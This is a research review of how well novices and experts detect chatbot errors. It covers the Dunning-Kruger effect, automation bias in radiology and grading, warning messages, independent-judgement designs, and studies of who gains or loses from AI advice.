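Searching did help, however. Non-experts did only slightly better than guessing before they had any help, but ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers scored 73 percent on average, though that average is uncertain with so few people. The best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while the worst two scored 50 and 58 percent.

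These results suggest that a search engine is more useful if someone researches each two-option question before seeing the AI's answer, then flags any answer that differs from hers. If she is right 73 percent of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she will flag 73 percent of its wrong answers and 27 percent of its right ones. When she and the AI agree, they will be right about 89 percent of the time. The real benefit would be smaller because some questions are hard for both of them, but she would know which answers to take to an expert.

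### When surface cues are informative

A cue is useful if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, or the reverse. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and says it is unsure about 12 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. Then 60 percent of its unsure answers are wrong, compared with 10 percent of the rest, so even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If it were unsure about 4 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, 20 percent of the answers in each group would be wrong, and its stated uncertainty would not help the reader. Stated confidence also would not have helped readers spot the errors of the chatbot that was highly confident in all its wrong answers about Indian contract law.

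Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if a model's tone matched its internal confidence. They selected the cases from their second experiment where the two agreed, such as when the model said "I am not sure" about an answer with a low internal probability. In these cases, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers didn't choose more correct answers, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them what a better one would be.

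People can also notice when a model's replies contradict each other, even if they know no law or medicine. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had earlier answered one of the four wrongly. On that question, 72 people ended up with the right answer. In 40 of these cases, they had drawn out contradictions, worked out the answer by asking in different ways, or both. But this doesn't work when a model is consistently wrong, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it may work less well as models improve. Overall, participants were right only 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for GPT-3.5 alone.

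The topic of a question can also help people judge whether an answer is right. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, ChatGPT made errors on 45 percent of the most viewed questions and 58 percent of the least viewed, probably because its training data covered popular topics better. Its answers to popular questions were also wordier, so longer answers may have been slightly more likely to be right. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, length was unrelated to accuracy because the researchers varied it regardless of whether the answer was right.

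A cue that works for one model may fail for another, and users without outcome feedback may not notice. For example, the reader who took slang as a sign of a human author did well with articles by two models and badly with those by a third.

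## Do novices know that they cannot judge the answer?

A patient who can't tell whether a chatbot's medical answer is right is safer if she knows that she can't, because she can then ask a doctor. Studies have repeatedly found that people who do badly on a test think they did much better than they did, but psychologists disagree about whether unskilled people are worse than everyone else at judging their own performance. People who use AI also overrate their performance, though the main experiments on this used problems that require no specialist knowledge.

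### The double curse

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people often need the same skills to give a right answer as to recognise one, whoever gives it. Someone who doesn't know that "between you and I" is ungrammatical will write it, and will also overlook it in a colleague's letter. People who lack a skill would therefore make more mistakes and notice fewer of them, which Kruger and Dunning called a "dual burden" and psychologists also call the double curse.

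Cornell students took four tests and estimated how they ranked among their peers. A student at the 12th percentile outscores about 12 percent of the others.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's actual percentile | Bottom quarter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how funny jokes are | 65 | 12th | 58th |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12th | 62nd |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13th | 53rd |

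Several weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the 17 lowest scorers and the 19 highest to grade five other students' answers. The grades the low scorers gave were off by about 3.5 questions per 20-question test, compared with about 1.8 for the high scorers. The low scorers still thought highly of their own work after seeing better tests. The high scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed everyone else knew as much as they did.

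A simple calculation shows why weak students would grade badly. Suppose a grader answers each question herself and marks another student's answer wrong whenever it differs from hers. Each question had five options. If she gets a share *a* of the questions right and her mistakes are random, her hit rate exceeds her false-alarm rate by

*a* − (1 − *a*)/4

The top quarter of graders had answered 82 percent of the grammar questions correctly, which gives a gap of about 78 percentage points. The bottom quarter had answered 46 percent correctly, which gives a gap of about 33 points. Someone who guesses every answer has a gap of zero. The bottom quarter's real gap was probably smaller than 33 points, because people often choose the same tempting wrong option.

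The card puzzles tested whether training could improve self-assessment. One puzzle shows four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number breaks the rule. A and 7 is a tempting answer, but the 7 can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

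The lowest-scoring students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave half of all the students a ten-minute lesson on testing such rules, and the other half an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among the lowest scorers, those who had the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who did not. Since nearly all of these answers were wrong, the trained students caught more than 90 percent of their own mistakes, and the untrained students caught about a third.

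The trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The lesson didn't simply make people less confident, because trained students in the top quarter raised their estimates. But all the puzzles depended on the same kind of reasoning, so a ten-minute lesson could teach most of what the students needed, whereas it would not teach a patient enough medicine to check a diagnosis.

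### How statistics can produce the same pattern

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, offered a simpler explanation for the self-estimates. (Joachim Krueger and Justin Kruger are different people.) Most people think they are better than average, and their estimates only loosely match their true rank. These two facts are enough to make low scorers look especially unaware.

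For example, suppose that everyone's estimates average the 60th percentile and rise by 0.3 points for each point of true rank:

estimate = 60 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

| Quarter | Average true percentile | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 48.75 | 36 points too high |
| Second | 37.5 | 56.25 | 19 points too high |
| Third | 62.5 | 63.75 | 1 point too high |
| Top | 87.5 | 71.25 | 16 points too low |

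The bottom quarter appears badly deluded and the top quarter modest, although everyone follows the same rule and has equal self-insight. Kruger and Dunning had argued that a purely statistical effect would produce equally large errors at both ends. In this example, both errors would be 26 points if the estimates averaged the 50th percentile, but everyone adds ten points, which makes the error larger at the bottom and smaller at the top.

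The usual analysis also uses each test score twice, once to rank people and once to calculate their error. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". A student who normally gets 12 questions right but gets 8 on an unlucky day will drop into a lower group. If she estimates her score at 12, she will count as overconfident, even though she knows her usual level.

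Low scorers also have more mistakes to overlook, as the psychology blog Replication Index points out. If two students are equally good at spotting their mistakes and each notices half of them, one who makes 12 will overestimate her score by 6 points and one who makes 2 will overestimate hers by 1.

These objections challenge the explanation more than the basic finding. In the example, people near the bottom still think they are about average, and a patient who overrates herself this much is in danger even if everyone else makes the same kind of mistake. But averages can hide large differences between people. A critic writing in Scientific American reports that nearly 80 percent of the unskilled students in his team's data judged their ability fairly well.

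The objections also don't explain the training result, because Kruger and Dunning chose at random who received the lesson. And a general tendency to overrate oneself doesn't explain why weak students graded other people's tests less accurately. The grading result is the most relevant to judging AI output, although it comes from only 36 students.

### Testing the two explanations

If low scorers have less self-insight, their errors should vary more widely, or the line relating estimates to true ability should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for both patterns in people's estimates of their own intelligence and found little sign of either. But Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that the similar spread of errors probably resulted from how the two researchers had recoded people's answers.

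In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) used far more data to compare the explanations. They repeated the grammar and logical reasoning tests online, with about 3,500 people in each, and fitted two mathematical models to the results. In both models, a person starts with a belief about her ability, judges whether she got each question right, and uses those judgments to revise the belief. Each judgment is wrong with probability *ε*. If *ε* is 0, she always knows whether she was right, and if it is 0.5, her judgments are no better than chance.

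One model gives everyone the same *ε*. Even this model predicts that low scorers will overestimate themselves, because people who can't fully trust their judgments of each answer rely partly on what they believed beforehand. The other model includes the double curse by letting *ε* fall as the score rises:

*ε* = *ε*₀ − *α* × (share of questions answered correctly)

The model with the double curse fitted both data sets better, and the improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance. For logical reasoning, the best-fitting *ε* was 0.50 for someone with no right answers and 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For grammar, it was 0.45 and 0.35. By these estimates, even the best performers knew surprisingly little about which of their answers were right, though a high *ε* may also reflect people's general reluctance to change their opinion of themselves.

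Letting *ε* vary improved the fit only slightly, reducing the squared error of the predictions by about 1 percent for grammar and 1.6 percent for logic. The models also differ most at the extremes, where Jansen and colleagues had the fewest people. Low performers probably have more trouble seeing their mistakes, but much of their overestimation comes from causes that affect everyone.

### When the answer is the AI's

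Someone reading a chatbot's reply is in much the same position as the students who graded other people's grammar tests. She can't recognize a mistake if she lacks the knowledge needed to spot it, though she might be more critical than if she had written the answer herself, because she has no pride in it.

AI also removes a warning that people used to get when they couldn't answer a question themselves. Kruger and Dunning noted that people overrate themselves only if they know enough to think they can answer correctly. Most people know they can't translate a Slovenian proverb or diagnose acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord, because they don't know where to begin. A chatbot can supply a translation or a diagnosis within seconds, so the user doesn't get stuck.

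She would probably still admit that she can't check the Slovenian. The diagnosis is more likely to mislead her, because it may come with a list of symptoms that she can compare with her own. If they match, she may feel that the chatbot has taught her enough to check the diagnosis, although she doesn't know which other diseases cause the same symptoms. This is an inference from Kruger and Dunning's account, which is much older than chatbots.

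Some people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches who can't dunk and art appraisers who lack a calligrapher's steady hand. These people have plenty of knowledge and lack a physical skill, whereas the patient lacks the knowledge.

Even a modest person may trust an answer too much. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores while believing they did worse than others. So a user who says "I'm no lawyer" may still be too sure that a contract clause is valid. Her modesty may even make her less willing to question the chatbot, much as less experienced clinicians in earlier experiments deferred more to AI.

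### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people judge their own performance when they use AI. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the US Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT open beside each question, and had to send it at least one message per question. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues added a group without AI and promised extra money for accurate estimates.

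| | Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | Experiment 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one | 62% | 62% | 61% |

ChatGPT helped people solve more problems, but they scored slightly below ChatGPT's score of 13.65 on its own. They were hardly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and promising them money didn't fix this.

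These results don't show that AI makes people overestimate themselves more, despite the headline of *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an Aalto University news article republished by the Finnish research institute HIIT. In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores as much as people with it. The first experiment suggested an increase, but it had no group without AI. It compared its participants with those in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, who overestimated their scores on the same test by only 1.4 points.

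People with ChatGPT misjudged the system as well as themselves. Before the first experiment, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would solve about 16.5 of the 20 problems. Afterward, they thought it would have solved about 17.7, four more than it really did. (The averages are rough because some people evidently entered numbers above 20.) Working with ChatGPT had not made their estimate more accurate, which isn't surprising, since nobody told them which answers were right.

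Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared among people using AI. Their statistical model includes a measure of how loosely people's self-estimates follow their ability. A value above 1 means low performers misjudge themselves more than high performers do. The measure was 1.78 in Jansen and colleagues' data and 1.01 with ChatGPT. In the second experiment, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it.

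This doesn't mean that weak reasoners had gained self-insight. About 59 percent of participants in the first experiment described relying heavily on ChatGPT without questioning it, and about three-quarters of their messages copied all or part of the question. As a result, their scores were bunched together, with more than half getting 14, 15 or 16 and nobody scoring higher. When strong and weak reasoners both paste in the question and accept the reply, their scores mainly measure ChatGPT's ability, so researchers can't use them to tell who is unskilled. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they had done.

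### Knowing about AI and knowing the field

Knowledge of AI didn't help people judge their performance either. In both experiments, participants who used ChatGPT rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. In the second experiment, their confidence was also a slightly worse guide to which answers were right.

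Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the Aalto University article that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the data don't show that one causes the other. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the differences between people, and the questionnaire measured what they said they knew about AI. Someone who exaggerates her knowledge of AI may exaggerate her test score too. A test of AI knowledge might give a different result.

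The experiments provide even less evidence about domain knowledge, because the questions didn't require any. For one question, participants read a short argument about lie detectors and chose what its author implied. Fernandes and colleagues also didn't measure how well the ChatGPT users could reason without help, so they couldn't compare strong and weak reasoners who had used the same AI.

In a better test, people would first take an exam in a specialist field, such as contract law, without using AI. They would then check an AI's answers to other questions in that field and estimate what share of the errors they had caught. If the double curse applies to AI output, those with the lowest exam scores would catch the fewest errors and overestimate that share the most, so they would think the AI more reliable than it is. A separate exam on how AI systems work could show whether knowing about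 AI makes any difference.

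## Why do experts accept AI errors they could have caught?

People who know a field still accept some errors that they have the knowledge to catch. A doctor who knows that mammograms miss some cancers might skim a chatbot's reply and never ask herself whether its advice is right. Or she might read it closely, feel that something is off and let it stand because the chatbot is usually reliable. She corrects a wrong output only if she examines it, recognises the error and then acts. The share of errors she corrects is therefore

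*s* × *d* × *a*

where *s* is the share of wrong outputs she examines, *d* is the share of those in which she recognises the error, and *a* is the share of recognised errors that she corrects. If the three are 60, 80 and 75 percent, she corrects only 36 percent of the errors, although a test of her knowledge would put her at 80 percent.

An experiment with a made-up disease shows how large the loss can be. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. Everyone first had to pass a practice test. In their third experiment, people working alone misclassified 4 percent of the samples with 60 percent dark cells. Others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was always wrong about these samples and right about the rest, and they misclassified 35 percent of them.

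About 81 percent of this second group said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the AI's error rate was 19 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent. They had all the skill the task required, though they weren't medical experts. They may have stopped looking at the samples, or looked and doubted what they saw.

### Looking for errors

Checking pays off less as errors become rarer. If a check takes *t* minutes, the AI's error rate is *e* and the checker's hit rate is *h*, each error caught costs on average

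*t* / (*eh*)

minutes. With ten-minute checks and a hit rate of 70 percent, that is about 71 minutes when the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time and about 24 hours when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. An expert who stops checking the better AI isn't necessarily careless, though a single missed cancer may matter more than a day's work.

Radiologists do seem to miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two readings of the same 758 mammography exams, half of which showed cancer. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had detected 61 percent of these cancers and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the healthy exams. When radiologists read the exams as a set, they detected 81 percent and wrongly flagged 33 percent. They may have looked harder at the set, but they were also much more willing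 to flag an exam.

Experiments in which an AI is wrong one time in five may therefore overstate how many errors people would catch at work. Planting errors in routine work might make experts more watchful, but it would probably also make them reject more good outputs.

AI support partly reversed the change. It cut the false alarm rate to 14 percent, but the detection rate also fell, to 75 percent. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it.

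A run of correct outputs may also reduce checking. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the AI's first ten recommendations were all correct. People who had been told nothing about its accuracy then followed its wrong recommendations more often in the second half of the session than in the first. They may have been making less effort, or they may have come to believe the AI about those samples. The second experiment showed no clear increase.

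The evidence on time pressure is thinner. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) cite research from the 1990s to argue that people defer to a machine more when they are short of time and know that it usually outperforms them. They didn't vary the time available in their own work.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

An expert who checks an AI's answer may still miss an error because the answer has changed what she looks at. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI to list a contract's weak clauses might judge every item on the list correctly but never think about a clause the AI left out.

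Requarth describes an experiment in which estate agents averaging seven to nine years' experience saw listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, while most of the agents said they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

One medical example involves older computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such software. The original analysis found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis separated readers by skill and cancers by difficulty. The software raised detection of 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled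 readers, but lowered detection of 15 relatively difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points among the six most skilled readers.

The software had marked most of the easy cancers. If it left many of the difficult ones unmarked, the best readers may have taken the missing mark as reassurance and overlooked cancers they would have found on their own. Eugenio Alberdi, one of the researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that an analysis of cancers the software had failed to mark showed that "the computer was biasing people's decisions".

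But the finding for the best readers is based on 90 readings, of which the software caused about 13 to be wrong. The confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The analysis was also exploratory, and readers chosen for high scores tend to do somewhat worse the next time, with or without software. A later comparison, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, found that seven breast radiologists detected about 74 percent of tumour masses without the software and 73 percent with it, so the loss probably doesn't affect specialists in general.

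### Acting on a doubt

In Dong and colleagues' teaching-video experiment, 12 expert raters first scored each video alone. They then saw the AI's scores, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own. They flagged 44 percent of the planted errors and only 10 percent of the correct ratings, but they changed only 21 percent of their own scores where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17 percent where it was right.

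Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But a rater who spots a planted error has no reason to change a score she gave before seeing it, because keeping her own score means rejecting the AI's. The low revision rate is more of a problem where the AI was right and the rater was wrong. However, in a workplace where the AI's score stands unless someone overrides it, a rater who spotted the error but changed nothing would let it through.

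Experts can also misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. A radiologist may therefore rely on AI too little in general and still become more confident in a mistake when the AI makes it too.

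### Teachers who left a wrong mark standing

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a marking error so easy to detect that a lack of knowledge could hardly explain missing it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were right and a mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the mark was too harsh. The others saw work with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. They told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, then asked what mark the work deserved.

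The outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points.

| Given mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 points (22 percent) larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points (14 percent). When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

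The label matters less than the fact that teachers left much of the error in place under both labels. Even with the correct answers marked in front of them, they removed only about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one, including when they thought a colleague had made it. Some of this may have been deliberate, because teachers often consider a student's effort or circumstances, and several said so in their comments. The main result also held when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

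Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to an AI's harshness in particular because strictness looks like competence. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73 percent of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two overlap.

This explanation doesn't fit all of their results. They say the analysis links the AI label with higher perceived ability, but they also report that teachers rated the AI below the human colleague on ability, even when the mark was harsh. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They accepted harsh marks despite their low opinion of AI, and Rigissa Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that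 "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Years of teaching made no significant difference to the effect.

Each teacher marked one exercise in a survey that affected no real students. Teachers might take more care when marking their own students' work, or less when they have many scripts to mark in a short time.

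### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

The obvious remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested several messages in their tissue experiments. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was always wrong, while it was advising them:

| Message | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
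| "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% | 29% |
| General warning, second experiment | about 17% | about 30% |
| General warning, third experiment | 32% | 35% |

The first two messages contain the same information, and the difference between their results wasn't statistically significant. The general warning said that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. It helped in the second experiment, but when Vicente and Matute repeated the test, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Even with the most successful message, people made more errors than those who worked without AI in the third experiment, whose error rate was 4 percent.

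A warning helps if it raises people's hit rate more than their false-alarm rate. That was possible here because anyone who looked carefully at a sample could usually classify it. On a harder task, suspicion may lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

This may be what happened in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025). In the experiment, 131 people classified either abstract shapes or photographs that might be AI-generated, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. The advice was right about 90 percent of the time at first, worsened in steps to 45 percent and then recovered. All participants were told that the AI was good but fallible. One group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

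Peters and Scharlau measured performance with *d*′, which rises as people get better at telling two categories apart. The AI's advice raised it by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the sceptical group. That difference is small and uncertain, but the sceptical group clearly gained less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5). Wrong advice hurt the two groups about equally, so the instruction gave no measurable protection against it.

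Neither experiment tested experts. A pharmacist might benefit more from the same warning because she knows which details to check. Megalokonomou argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to learn how and when their judgment is likely to fail. She is developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea, but has not yet reported whether it works.

### Judging separately before combining

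Another remedy is to have experts judge the case before they see the AI's answer. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a small study suggesting that this could help radiologists who use detection software. The weak order effect among physicians diagnosing skin conditions also supports this approach. Judging first may also help experts keep using their skills.

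Berger and colleagues examined a stricter version, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing data sets, with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

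When the AI was right, the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice, but when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, not because the tree caught more AI errors. With gains and losses of that size, it would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time.

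The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who had reached their own answer mostly kept it, whether or not they should have. This protected them from the AI's errors but also led them to reject much of its good advice. The tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, but they often made the same mistakes as the AI, probably because the same cases were hard for both. The tree is therefore better at keeping people from ignoring good advice than at keeping them from accepting bad advice. An organisation that worries mainly about rare, disastrous AI errors might reasonably prefer the usual arrangement.

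The tree's accuracy also depends on the skill of the people in it. In a set of hotel reviews, where people working alone detected fakes only 51 percent of the time, the tree did worse than AI advice with some kinds of explanation. It was most accurate when a strong performer broke the ties, and slightly less accurate than ordinary AI advice when a weak one did. A hospital could have its senior specialists break ties, but they would have many cases to review, because 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a tie-breaker.

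Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers that people had given separately, so nobody has shown that teams would behave the same way. A tie-breaker who knows that a colleague and an AI have already disagreed might look harder or try to guess which answer came from the AI. The method also needs answers that are easy to compare, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Two legal memos can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and someone would still have to read both to see whether either had misstated a case.

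## Who gains when the AI is right, and who loses when it is wrong?

When an AI's output is good, the people who do a task worst on their own usually gain the most from it. This narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, an effect called skill-leveling. Weaker workers gain by accepting answers better than their own, but the same habit hurts them when the AI's answers are worse. It is less certain that they also lose the most, because they would have gotten fewer answers right on their own.

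### Writing and customer support

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. For the second task, half of the participants could use ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when the experiment took place. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

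ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points and finished sooner. Those with high grades kept their high grades and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

The weaker writers may not have learned to write better. A third of the group with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its text unedited. Those who edited it spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting it in, and users' work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. Grades probably depended less on ability because many people handed in the same program's work. The tasks also didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so ChatGPT had little opportunity to be wrong.

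The best-known workplace evidence is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,179 customer support agents with an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14 percent on average in the 2023 version of their paper, according to *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, reports that newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled got no significant help. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones, so the AI may have passed on the better agents' methods.

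Later evidence is less favourable to the top agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved conversations with customers without resolving more of their problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best-performing agents.

### Why weaker workers gain more

Suppose a worker's own text would score *s*, the AI's text would score *q*, and the worker uses the AI's text in a share *w* of cases. The average change in the worker's score is

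*w*(*q* − *s*)

If the AI's text scores 6, a weak writer who would score 3 alone has more to gain than a strong writer who would score 5. If both use the AI's text two-thirds of the time, the weak writer gains an average of 2 points and the strong writer about 0.7.

If the AI's text scores only 2, the weak writer loses about 0.7 points and the strong one loses 2. When everyone defers equally, bad output therefore also narrows the gap, because it lowers the strong writer's score more. The strong writer loses less than the weak one only if she accepts the bad text in fewer than about 22 percent of cases, so she has to recognise most of it as bad.

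Strong students may have lost out in this way in Choi and Schwarcz's experiment with law school exams. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI helped the weakest students enormously but lowered the performance of stronger ones.

### Consultants with a task that GPT-4 got wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with AI completed 12 percent more of the tasks than those without it, and graders scored their work about 30 percent higher.

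Consultants who scored in the bottom half on a practice task improved more with AI than those in the top half, though both groups improved. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without AI, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time. Noy and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing people who used AI with people who had none.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet they received seemed complete, but notes from interviews with insiders contained details that changed what the numbers meant. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given all the material. According to One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, the researchers had trouble finding such a task and chose this one because the AI's answer would be wrong but convincing.

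| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

If the groups were equally able, using GPT-4 reduced the second group's correct answers by about one-sixth and the third group's by nearly three-tenths. The lesson on writing prompts may have encouraged people to rely on the AI, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

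The people who graded coherence didn't know which recommendation was correct. After adjustment for other differences, wrong recommendations written with AI scored roughly 7 out of 10, while correct ones written without it scored about 6. A manager who judged only by the quality of the argument would therefore tend to prefer the wrong advice.

The main results don't show whether weaker consultants lost more than stronger ones. Consultants who had solved a similar practice case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve this one, but that figure combines those with and without AI. The experiment also included only one task of this kind, and a newer model might solve it.

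### Business owners with good and bad advice

Real advice often mixes good and bad suggestions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms and fast-food restaurants. Half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions through WhatsApp, and the other half received a standard business guide. The adviser gave three to five suggestions per question, and the average owner using it received nearly two dozen.

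In the published version, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But it made results nearly 10 percent worse for owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, and may have made them over 15 percent better for those above it. The evidence is stronger for the loss (p = 0.02) than for the gain (p = 0.09), after Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several effects.

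Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker owners more often cut prices or spent more on advertising, while the stronger ones chose changes that suited their businesses. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

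Following the AI too readily can't fully explain the weaker owners' losses, because nobody could act on everything it suggested. Suppose half the suggestions would raise profits by 25 percent, half would lower them by 25 percent, and each owner tries one. Owners who chose at random would break even on average. To gain 15 percent on average, owners would have to choose a good suggestion 80 percent of the time. An average loss of 10 percent would mean they chose a good one only 30 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Generic suggestions such as price cuts may have attracted weaker owners because they are easy to understand and carry out. The advice may also have been harmful on average, and the weaker owners didn't filter it.

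The owners could see their takings, but not what they would have earned without the AI, so they got poor feedback on the advice.

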